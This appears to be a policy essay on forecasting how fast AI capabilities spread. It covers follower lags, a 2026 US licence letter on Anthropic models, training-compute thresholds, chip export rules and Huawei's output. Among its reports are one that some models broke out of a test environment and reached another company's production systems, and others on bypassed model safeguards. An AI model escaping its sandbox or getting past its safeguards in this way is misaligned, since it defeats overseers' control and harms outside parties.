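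He also expected future leading models to be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3. He was right about cost, since GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. But the time needed to catch up seems to have shrunk. By late 2026 Chinese developers had for some time been only about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 23 months for OPT-175B, because it describes a gap between two countries and the newspaper doesn't give the method behind it. Still, it would probably have been wrong to conclude from rising costs and growing secrecy that followers would fall further behind.

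One reason is that the open models came from companies outside the group of three, and these companies did not have to follow OpenAI and Google in keeping their work secret. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba later took the lead in open-weight models.

Followers also found a route that Cottier's study did not cover: distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. He considered open publication, deliberate replication, small improvements on existing methods and independent discovery, but left out leaks and espionage because they seemed to have played no part so far. American companies have since accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns and attributed them to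 developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that its latest model owed its performance to distillation. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much distillation shortens the lag, since both the accusers and the accused have an interest in the answer.

Cottier also expected about 20 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, but his definition of such models quickly went out of date. Many later models save computation by using only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion at once. It is much better than GPT-3 but wouldn't count under Cottier's definition. Anyone scoring the forecast today would have to choose between its wording and its evident purpose.

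### Why a follower can catch up and still be behind

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how capability spreads. Money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. If i is the amount invested, f_h the effect of hardware, f_a the effect of algorithms and p the performance of the resulting model, then

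p = f_a(f_h(i))

Improvements in hardware and algorithms produce the access and performance effects, and the combined improvement can be fast. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of almost four each year.

In this example with invented numbers, three developers have fixed annual budgets, and each dollar buys four times as much effective computing power as it did the year before. The table shows each developer's effective computing power in millions of year-0 dollars.

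| Developer | Annual budget | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $160 million | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| University group | $2.5 million | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 |

If a dangerous capability requires 160 units, the leader has it in year 0, the smaller company in year 2 and the university group in year 3. Access has spread, but the leader still has 64 times as much effective computing power as the university group.

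The lag in this example follows from a formula:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's when the leader trains its model, and g is the factor by which the follower's effective computing power grows each year. For the smaller company, R is 16 and g is 4, so it takes ln(16)/ln(4) = 2 years to match the leader's model.

If both companies double their budgets every year, the follower's effective computing power grows eightfold a year and the lag drops to 16 months, although the leader still spends 16 times as much. If only the leader doubles its budget, the follower needs two and a half years to match the model the leader trains in year 1, and the lag grows by half a year every year. So a forecaster who knows only how fast chips and algorithms improve can't tell whether the lag will grow or shrink.

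The formula also gives a rough check on claims about particular followers. Even with eightfold growth, a developer relying on its own budget can stay within six months of the leader only if it spends more than a third as much. A company that stays that close on a sixteenth of the leader's budget must have another advantage, such as unusually good algorithms, other people's published research or distillation.

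Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions in the second half of the paper. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their better algorithms to themselves, which widens the gap. Releasing a model's weights narrows it, because anyone who can afford to run the model gets its abilities at once. Useful performance can also have a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better.

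A ceiling can also come from the test alone. If a benchmark in the invented example gave full marks at 160 units, all three developers would score 100 percent in year 3 and the lag would appear to be gone.

### Measuring the lag

Measuring a lag means choosing two dates and deciding what counts as a match.

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how much the measured lag depends on the starting date. An independent researcher who posts as Teortaxes argued that Mythos had reached its preview stage inside the company in early February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its system card for Fable 5, a related model that it released to the public, is dated 9 June. If all three versions are treated as equally capable, a rival that matched them on 1 December would have lagged by ten months counting from February, nearly eight from April, or less than six from June.

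The right dates to compare depend on the decision. A government that wants to know how quickly a rival's engineers work should compare when each side finished its model. A hospital that needs time to repair its software before attackers get a similar tool should measure from when it or its suppliers can use the leading model to when attackers can use an equivalent.

The choice of benchmark can affect the measured lag even more. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. Within about a week it overtook Fable 5 on a web page design leaderboard, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. By that measure, the lag was a matter of weeks. On a broader index, GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model less capable than Fable 5. Teortaxes, who set aside its inability to process images, placed it between Opus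 4.7 and 4.8 and thought a Chinese developer would need several more months to reach Fable's level.

Open-weight models did less well on tests of hacking skill. British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) summarise the results in *Sovereign by necessity?* On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed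 models did so six or seven times.

The last comparison is uncertain because the samples are small. A model with a 30 percent success rate would still have about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The testers also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so an ordinary customer of those companies would get less help with an attack than the scores suggest. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying, so the gap may be smaller in practice for a would-be attacker than the tests indicate.

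An analyst still has to convert these scores into lags. For K3's 17 steps, that means finding the first closed model that averaged 17 steps under the same conditions and subtracting its date from K3's. The resulting lag would apply to attacks on simulated networks, but it would be weak evidence of how far K3 trails in biology or in writing software, just as GLM-5.2's success at web design was weak evidence of its ability to break into a browser.

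Analysts who leave out leading models that nobody has matched yet will tend to underestimate how long followers take, particularly for recent models, because the only recent leaders with a known lag are those that someone matched quickly. Suppose followers matched three leaders after four, five and six months, while a fourth leader has gone unmatched for nine months so far. The three completed cases average five months. Counting the fourth at its minimum of nine raises the average to six, and the true figure can only be higher. The median is safer because in this example it is five and a half months however long the fourth case takes. Medical researchers have standard methods for such data, since they often have to publish before every patient in a trial has recovered or died.

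Followers look closer to the leader than they are when the leader keeps a model secret, and further behind than they are when a follower does, as happened with Gopher for a year.

Logan Graham forecast that other companies would release models like Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. In July, less than four months later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. One incident is weaker evidence than a test, and OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. But it suggests that a second American company had hacking ability comparable to Mythos Preview's before the earliest date in Graham's range. Because his forecast was about released models, whether the incident counts against it depends on what OpenAI's customers could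 do with the models they had access to.

### The licence letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports suggest that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed their full ability to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

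The department relaxed the licence requirement in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The case for the letter depended on a forecast of when a substitute would appear. The government published no criteria for the restriction, so nobody outside it knows whether officials had such a forecast.

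Within a week of the letter, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which was close to Anthropic's less capable public models, so a foreign company that had used Fable for routine programming had a fairly good replacement. But the government was reportedly worried about exploit development, and K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models were still well behind in that. Under the foreign-availability test in the older export rules, which depends on whether the substitute is of comparable quality, officials could have defended the letter in June on grounds of hacking skill, but hardly on general usefulness.

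The restriction on Fable lasted 19 days, which is shorter than almost any estimate of the lag. It ended with new safeguards in place and no known equivalent on the market. The episode therefore does not test how long a licence requirement could have kept such a capability from foreign attackers.

A longer restriction would have been a harder problem because it might have changed the lag itself. Followers had kept within about six months of the leaders while they could query the leaders' models. Cutting them off would have taken away a source of training data as well as a product, which could have slowed them down, but it could also have led them to spend more. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. France's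 president reacted to the June letter by warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

An official who wants to use the past lag in such a decision therefore needs two forecasts, one for each policy. It would help to ask forecasters separately how much of the follower's recent progress came from access to the leader's outputs. If their answers range from almost none to most of it, the historical six-month lag is a poor guide to the lag once that access ends.

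### When will a Chinese model match Fable?

The licence letter and the release of GLM-5.2 prompted public forecasts of when Chinese models would reach Fable's level. When an X user asked Teortaxes on 18 June, he answered seven months, according to 财联社's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, replied "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, wrote that it "won't take that long".

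Readers soon disagreed about what these short statements meant. Seven months from the day of the question is mid-January 2027, but Teortaxes's reasoning pointed to November or December 2026. A South Korean report, 윤 (2026), in *머스크 “中 AI, 내년 3월 미국 따라잡아”…칭화대 교수 “더 빨라*, took the seven months to be how far GLM currently trailed Claude, not how long it still needed to catch up. Tang gave no date, but Shen (2026) supplied one in the headline *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, and Morales (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*, also put the deadline before the new year. The target had also changed by July, when ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described Tang's forecast as one about matching Mythos.

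Musk himself raised a more substantial problem. He thought Chinese developers might match Fable on benchmarks before the first quarter of 2027, but said that matching its "true usefulness" by then would be impressive. He argued that Anthropic's usefulness shows up more in its revenue than in test scores, and Tang conceded that Chinese AI was weak on revenue. But revenue would be a bad resolution criterion because Chinese companies charge far less for the same amount of text, so an equally useful model would earn them less. The American government also reduced Fable's sales for 19 days in June without making the model less useful.

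A workable criterion might be that, by 31 March 2027, a company based in China lets independent testers use a model that scores at least as well as Fable 5 did in June 2026 on three named tests. One would cover exploit development, another would cover long programming tasks, and the third would be a blind comparison of answers to real customers' requests. The criterion has to specify the June version because Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards before foreign users regained access, and the testers have to state whether they switched the safeguards off. The criterion also needs a limit on time or cost per task, because a model that takes four times as long to get the same score may not be a match in practice. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that in an early independent test, GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in November, took 431 minutes, while Google's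 Gemini 4 Neon took 109.

The natural baseline is that the recent lag continues. Six months after Fable's system card is 9 December 2026, so the trend alone implied a match before the end of the year. Tang's forecast, as reported in headlines, added little to that. Musk's was a little more pessimistic about China. Neither man gave a probability more precise than "probably", and both had commercial reasons to care how the race looked. Zhipu's share price in Hong Kong rose 37 percent on 22 June.

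As of 3 December 2026, no Chinese model was known to have matched Fable in independent tests. ChinaTalk had thought in July that K3 was getting close, but K3 fell well short on hacking tasks. Zhipu said GLM-5.4 performed like models three to four times its size, but published no benchmark results at launch to support this. Its larger successor, GLM-5.5, was due in November but did not appear. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it might come in the first quarter of 2027 or later, and another estimated that Moonshot's next flagship might not arrive until about mid-2027.

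These sources blamed the delays partly on better defences against distillation and partly on the new American rule on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects the rule to lengthen the lag. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the defences would have an effect sooner, because developers use other models' outputs mainly to refine a model after its basic training. The rule would matter more for the large training runs behind flagship releases.

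If no Chinese model matches Fable by the end of the year, Tang's forecast will have missed. He can fairly say that Washington changed the circumstances after he made it, but he attached no conditions to it. For an official, the reason for the miss matters more than the miss itself. If the rule caused the delay, the old six-month lag could still be a fair guide to what happens without such a rule. But GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect on 19 November, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

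A developer might also match a leading model without the public seeing it. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Zhipu has already become slower to share its weights. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing the model, but has given no date for GLM-5.4, saying it must first finish work on the model's security. A Chinese developer could therefore equal Fable in early 2027 while the best model that anyone can download stays several months further behind. Musk would then have been right about China, but an official who used his forecast to predict when attackers everywhere would have such a model would have predicted too early a date.

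## Training-compute thresholds and the AI Diffusion Framework

People can disagree for a long time about whether one model is as capable as another, as with Fable. Lawmakers have often avoided this problem by sorting models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer can work out before anyone tests the finished model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department chose the same figure for a new export control on model weights.

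Anyone who writes a training-compute threshold into a rule is forecasting how many models will exceed it, which matters because an office staffed to examine 20 models a year can't examine 100. They are also forecasting that training compute will remain a good guide to what a model can do.

### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed several thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers those that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at some task. Their simulation has five steps:

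1. Project the total computation used for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and use suggested 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, so the growth rate is (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.
2. Set aside the part that goes into training released models, which they put at 40 percent in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in the next two years. The rest goes to research experiments and to running models.
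3. Choose the share of that training compute taken by the year's largest model, mostly between 5 and 50 percent.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, where size means the computation used to train the model. In past years, models of size m or smaller received a share of about (m/M)ᵏ, where M is the size of the largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models more than a tenth as large as the leader receive 90 percent.
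5. Draw models at random until each size band has used up its allocation, then count the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table shows the median cumulative number of models, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
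| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These aren't forecasts of how many models the EU will have to supervise. Developers may never offer some of the models in Europe, and the Act may also cover companies that modify someone else's model, which the simulation doesn't count.

A regulator could instead set a threshold relative to the largest model so far. The median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If k is 1 and the largest model uses a share s of the year's training compute, the expected number of models within a factor of ten of it is ln(10)/s, or about 2.3/s. The middle of the range that Kumar and Manning used for s is about 0.16, which gives 15 models. A share of 0.05 gives 46 models and a share of 0.5 gives five. The forecast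 is steady because the formula doesn't depend on total compute and they assumed the same range for s every year.

They also backtested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 actual counts fell inside the 90 percent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had chosen their input ranges partly from the same years, and because in four of the 24 cases the method predicted exactly zero, since nobody was close to training so large a model. They also changed how they drew the largest model's share before forecasting 2025 to 2028, so the method they tested was not quite the one they used.

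### Counting models when developers disclose little

The forecast looks accurate for its early years. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the median forecast of 23, though Kumar and Manning had used the data to set the size of that year's largest model. By June 2025 Epoch AI counted 33. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows an average of about two new models a month in 2024. By extrapolation, that pace would have brought the total to 45 at the end of 2025, the same as the median forecast.

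Even the June figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. The count without them is 33, barely above the bottom of the interval forecast for six months later, but including them all would raise it to 55, well above the median forecast.

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and called ten speculative, and it gave no figure for eight of those ten. It included OpenAI's o1, for example, because o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough chips. It also included Inflection-2.5, although the developer's statement implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, a weaker model from the same company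 that used 10²⁵ FLOP.

For many other models, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known training compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. If its estimates for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are too high by the average factor, neither model belongs on the list.

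Forecasts for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold can be checked against even fewer models. Epoch AI's June list had two above that level, xAI's Grok 3 and, as a speculative entry, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is hardly more than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 3, its average rate since 2020, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Public data can't show whether growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped revealing their biggest runs.

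Kumar and Manning's growth rate for AI computation, 4.1 times a year, now looks high. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Over four years, the first rate compounds to about 280 times and the second to only 39. Chip sales are an imperfect measure of computation used, because companies can also keep their chips busier or switch more of their older ones to AI. The training share is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning started from an estimate that training took 40 percent of AI computation in 2024, while an Epoch AI model put it at 90 percent.

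Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out a month after Kumar and Manning's forecast. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. Its median scenario has about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, and its scenarios range from 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median for that date is 24. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both teams relied on the same database and their forecasts for the start of 2028 are much further apart, at 80 and 47.

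Epoch AI checked its scenarios by working out how much electricity they would require. It found that the demand in 2030 was unreasonably high, so it cut the assumed cost of the largest computing cluster in the median scenario from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. Other forecasters could copy this kind of check, which can expose a bad forecast years before the outcome is known.

Neither simulation allows for companies changing their behaviour in response to the threshold. A developer that can get nearly the same model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has a reason to stop there.

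### The weakening link between training compute and capability

When EU negotiators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that this had made total training compute a reasonable guide to capability, but that it was becoming less reliable.

One of the paper's examples is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 10 to 71 percent with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. That stage took a fifth as much computation as pre-training, so a regulator adding up the FLOP would have seen a 20 percent increase. The paper also compares GPT-4o and o1, which scored 48 and 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but this comparison depends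 on guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth as much computation.

A regulator could at least include this later training in the total, but policies often leave out other uses of computation. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, most policies count only the computation used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. At the same ratio, a company could train a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it private and release a smaller one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold.

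Training-compute totals also depend on how a rule treats text that one model writes to train another. Such text accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text and Biden's executive order did not, so the two rules would have given different totals for the same model. Neither counts the models that developers build to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Connecting a finished model to a web browser or programming tools can also make it much more useful without adding any training compute.

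Using a lot of training compute doesn't guarantee high capability either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Researchers who want to measure how far the link between compute and capability has weakened can't use the models whose training compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, because Epoch AI assumed that link when making the estimates.

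Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that no other measure selects them as well. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, a data centre can verify it without learning trade secrets, and cutting it usually makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler want the safety measures required of the developer to depend on evaluations of the model itself. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers accept much of this and expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models developers spend the most on.

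This reply works for harmless models above the line, which tests can clear, but it does little about dangerous models below the line, because nobody is obliged to test them. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later stages usually added around 1 percent to the computation, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. As a forecast, this was soon outdated, because R1-Zero exceeded that maximum by early 2025. According to the joint article, computation for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that uses a tenth as much computation as pre-training would nearly catch up with it in five months, and could then grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget.

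It is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less computation then produces the same capability, but that if smaller companies begin to cross it, that is a reason to raise it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes regulating the leading companies rather than individual models, and would cover the models they use only internally. That would avoid the arguments about what to count, but officials would still have to predict which companies will matter, and few of them would have included DeepSeek in 2023.

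### The country groups and caps of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department used the 10²⁶ threshold to impose export controls, a stricter measure than closer scrutiny. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with new exceptions, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains.

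For chips, officials sorted countries into three broad groups, one fewer than in the supercomputer rule of 1996. They exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, from the restrictions, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the groups. The Bureau also expanded a programme that approves trusted data-centre operators in advance, so that they could get chips more easily.

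The control on weights depended entirely on a forecast, because no publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when the Bureau issued it. Grok 3 became the first to do so a month later. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 such models by the end of 2028 roughly indicates the later workload, but it is too high because it includes open-weight models, which the rule did not control.

That exemption was sensible, since a licence can't recall weights that anyone can download. But it meant the control could keep a capability from a foreign buyer only until an open-weight model matched it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that lag had applied, refusing a licence would have delayed a buyer who wanted the weights for hacking by about half a year.

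### What the caps assumed about buyers

The Bureau justified the rule by citing American intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also expected large benefits in health care, education and food production if "validated entities operating under secure conditions" held the technology. Under the caps and the approval programme together, a foreign data-centre operator could have more American chips if it accepted American security conditions.

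The offer is attractive only to buyers who want more chips than the cap allows and can't get them elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country wants 100,000 H100-equivalents and has a cap of 40,000. If other suppliers can provide 10,000, the country is 50,000 short and its companies have a strong reason to accept the conditions. If other suppliers can provide 60,000, the country gets everything it wants, American firms lose 60,000 sales, and more than half of the country's chips are outside American supervision. If the country wants only 30,000, the cap doesn't limit its purchases.

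So officials had to forecast both demand and substitute supply for each of about 120 countries, and both forecasts had to hold for as long as the caps lasted. Supporters and critics would disagree about the supply forecast. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. That figure measures control of existing computing power, not capacity to make more chips for export. It is therefore not enough for a supporter to infer that most buyers had nowhere else to go in 2025, or for a critic to infer that any buyer who did go elsewhere would go to China and help pay for the growth of its chip industry.

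The objections that ended the rule were different. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), the Trump administration's Commerce Department called it burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations. A rule can be both and still keep chips from the buyers it is meant to exclude, so the reversal is not evidence that the demand forecasts were wrong.

Gupta and Reddie make the more basic objection that nobody had defined the harm the controls were supposed to prevent. Without a definition, they argue, a later administration could drop the rule without meeting any standard of evidence. They also object that the quotas were based on countries' alliances and place in supply chains rather than on any demonstrated danger. To show that restricting computing power can fail to achieve its purpose, they cite Ukrainian forces using small models with only millions of parameters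 on modest hardware, and Chinese companies that trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with American export rules.

The Ukrainian example is weak evidence against this rule because the Bureau was concerned with the most advanced models and large clusters of chips, not with every military use of AI. DeepSeek-R1 is a better counterexample because it was close to the leading models of its time, but it doesn't show how much better DeepSeek would have done with unrestricted chips.

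### A rule that never limited a shipment

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but its caps never stopped a sale, because the Bureau abandoned it before 15 May, when exporters would have had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau announced it would rescind and replace the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

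This makes one part of the forecast easier to test. Because no cap was in force, chip purchases by the 120 or so countries since May 2025 show roughly how many chips they wanted. An analyst can compare those purchases with the caps in the rule to see which caps would have been too low to meet demand, and when. Purchases between January and May are less useful, since buyers who expected a cap had a reason to order early. A worldwide chip shortage would hold purchases below demand. Some of the demand also came from Chinese companies, which were renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

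The forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP can also still be scored, since they hardly depended on whether the rule remained in place. Scoring them accurately requires better disclosure than developers have provided so far.

The four months provide much less evidence about how foreign buyers would have behaved under the caps. No operator had to choose between accepting the security conditions and doing without the extra chips. Companies and governments did react to the announcement, but lobbying against a rule that a new president may drop is different from complying with a lasting one. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it named them in a letter and set no FLOP threshold. Officials therefore didn't have to forecast how many models a threshold would catch, but other developers had no way to tell whether theirs would be restricted next.

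The supply of Chinese substitutes is the hardest part to estimate. Low Chinese chip exports to the 120 countries since May 2025 would not show that China could not have supplied more, because buyers who could get American chips had little reason to seek Chinese ones.

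## Selling H200 chips to China: forecasts of Huawei's output and of Chinese demand

China's ability to make AI chips was also in dispute when Washington reconsidered its controls on sales to China itself. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. It is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. Supporters of the sale relied on two forecasts: that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would fill any gap Nvidia left, and that Chinese companies would buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips once Washington allowed it.

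Nvidia had forecast Huawei's rise in a report to the administration, which The Wire China has reviewed. Nvidia wrote that Huawei's stockpile and the growing capacity of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia gave no date for this claim, so nobody can score it, but the report also included production figures that analysts can check. The Wire China credits the report and the personal diplomacy of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with winning the decision. American and Chinese officials had also been negotiating over trade, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast mattered.

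### How many chips Huawei makes

Six months before the decision, the government itself had given a much lower number. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce its Ascend AI chips would be "at or below 200,000" that year, according to Colaco. The Wire China attributes the figure to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who may also have used it, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports it as Kessler's, and Nimitz Tech (2025) lists Kessler as the witness at the hearing. Kessler also warned the subcommittee against "a false sense of security", because China was investing huge sums in chip production.

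Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that sells research on the chip industry, thought 200,000 was far too low (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who helped design the chip controls, used a figure of 800,000 for 2025. Journalists have reported Huawei's own targets for 2026, for example in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's output for 2025 and 2026.

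| Source | Date | Figure | What it counts | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 in 2025 | Capacity to produce chips | Ran the export controls |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 in 2025 | Finished chips shipped | Sell research; favour tighter controls |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million in 2025 | Chips sold | Wanted permission to sell to China |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 800,000 in 2025, at the high end of several estimates | Chips, converted to processing power | Helped design the controls |
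| Huawei | 2026 | 1.5 million in 2026, of which 750,000 of one new model | Chips | Wants customers |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Chips, converted to H100-equivalents | Research institute |

Nvidia did no modelling of its own and took its figures from outside groups, including SemiAnalysis, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and banks such as Morgan Stanley, so its figure of a million is hardly an independent estimate. Estimates differed even for the previous year, 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, Nvidia gave a range of 200,000 to 450,000 Ascends, and Patel and colleagues put the total at 507,000. Anyone extrapolating to 2025 therefore started from a number that was uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

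### Dies, memory and finished chips

Part of the confusion comes from the word "chip", which can mean a die (a single piece of silicon) or a finished device that contains several dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best model in 2025, combines two logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keep them supplied with data. The figures in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* imply about eight stacks per device. The number of 910Cs that Huawei can assemble is therefore roughly

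chips = min(d / 2, m / 8)

where d is the number of working logic dies and m the number of memory stacks.

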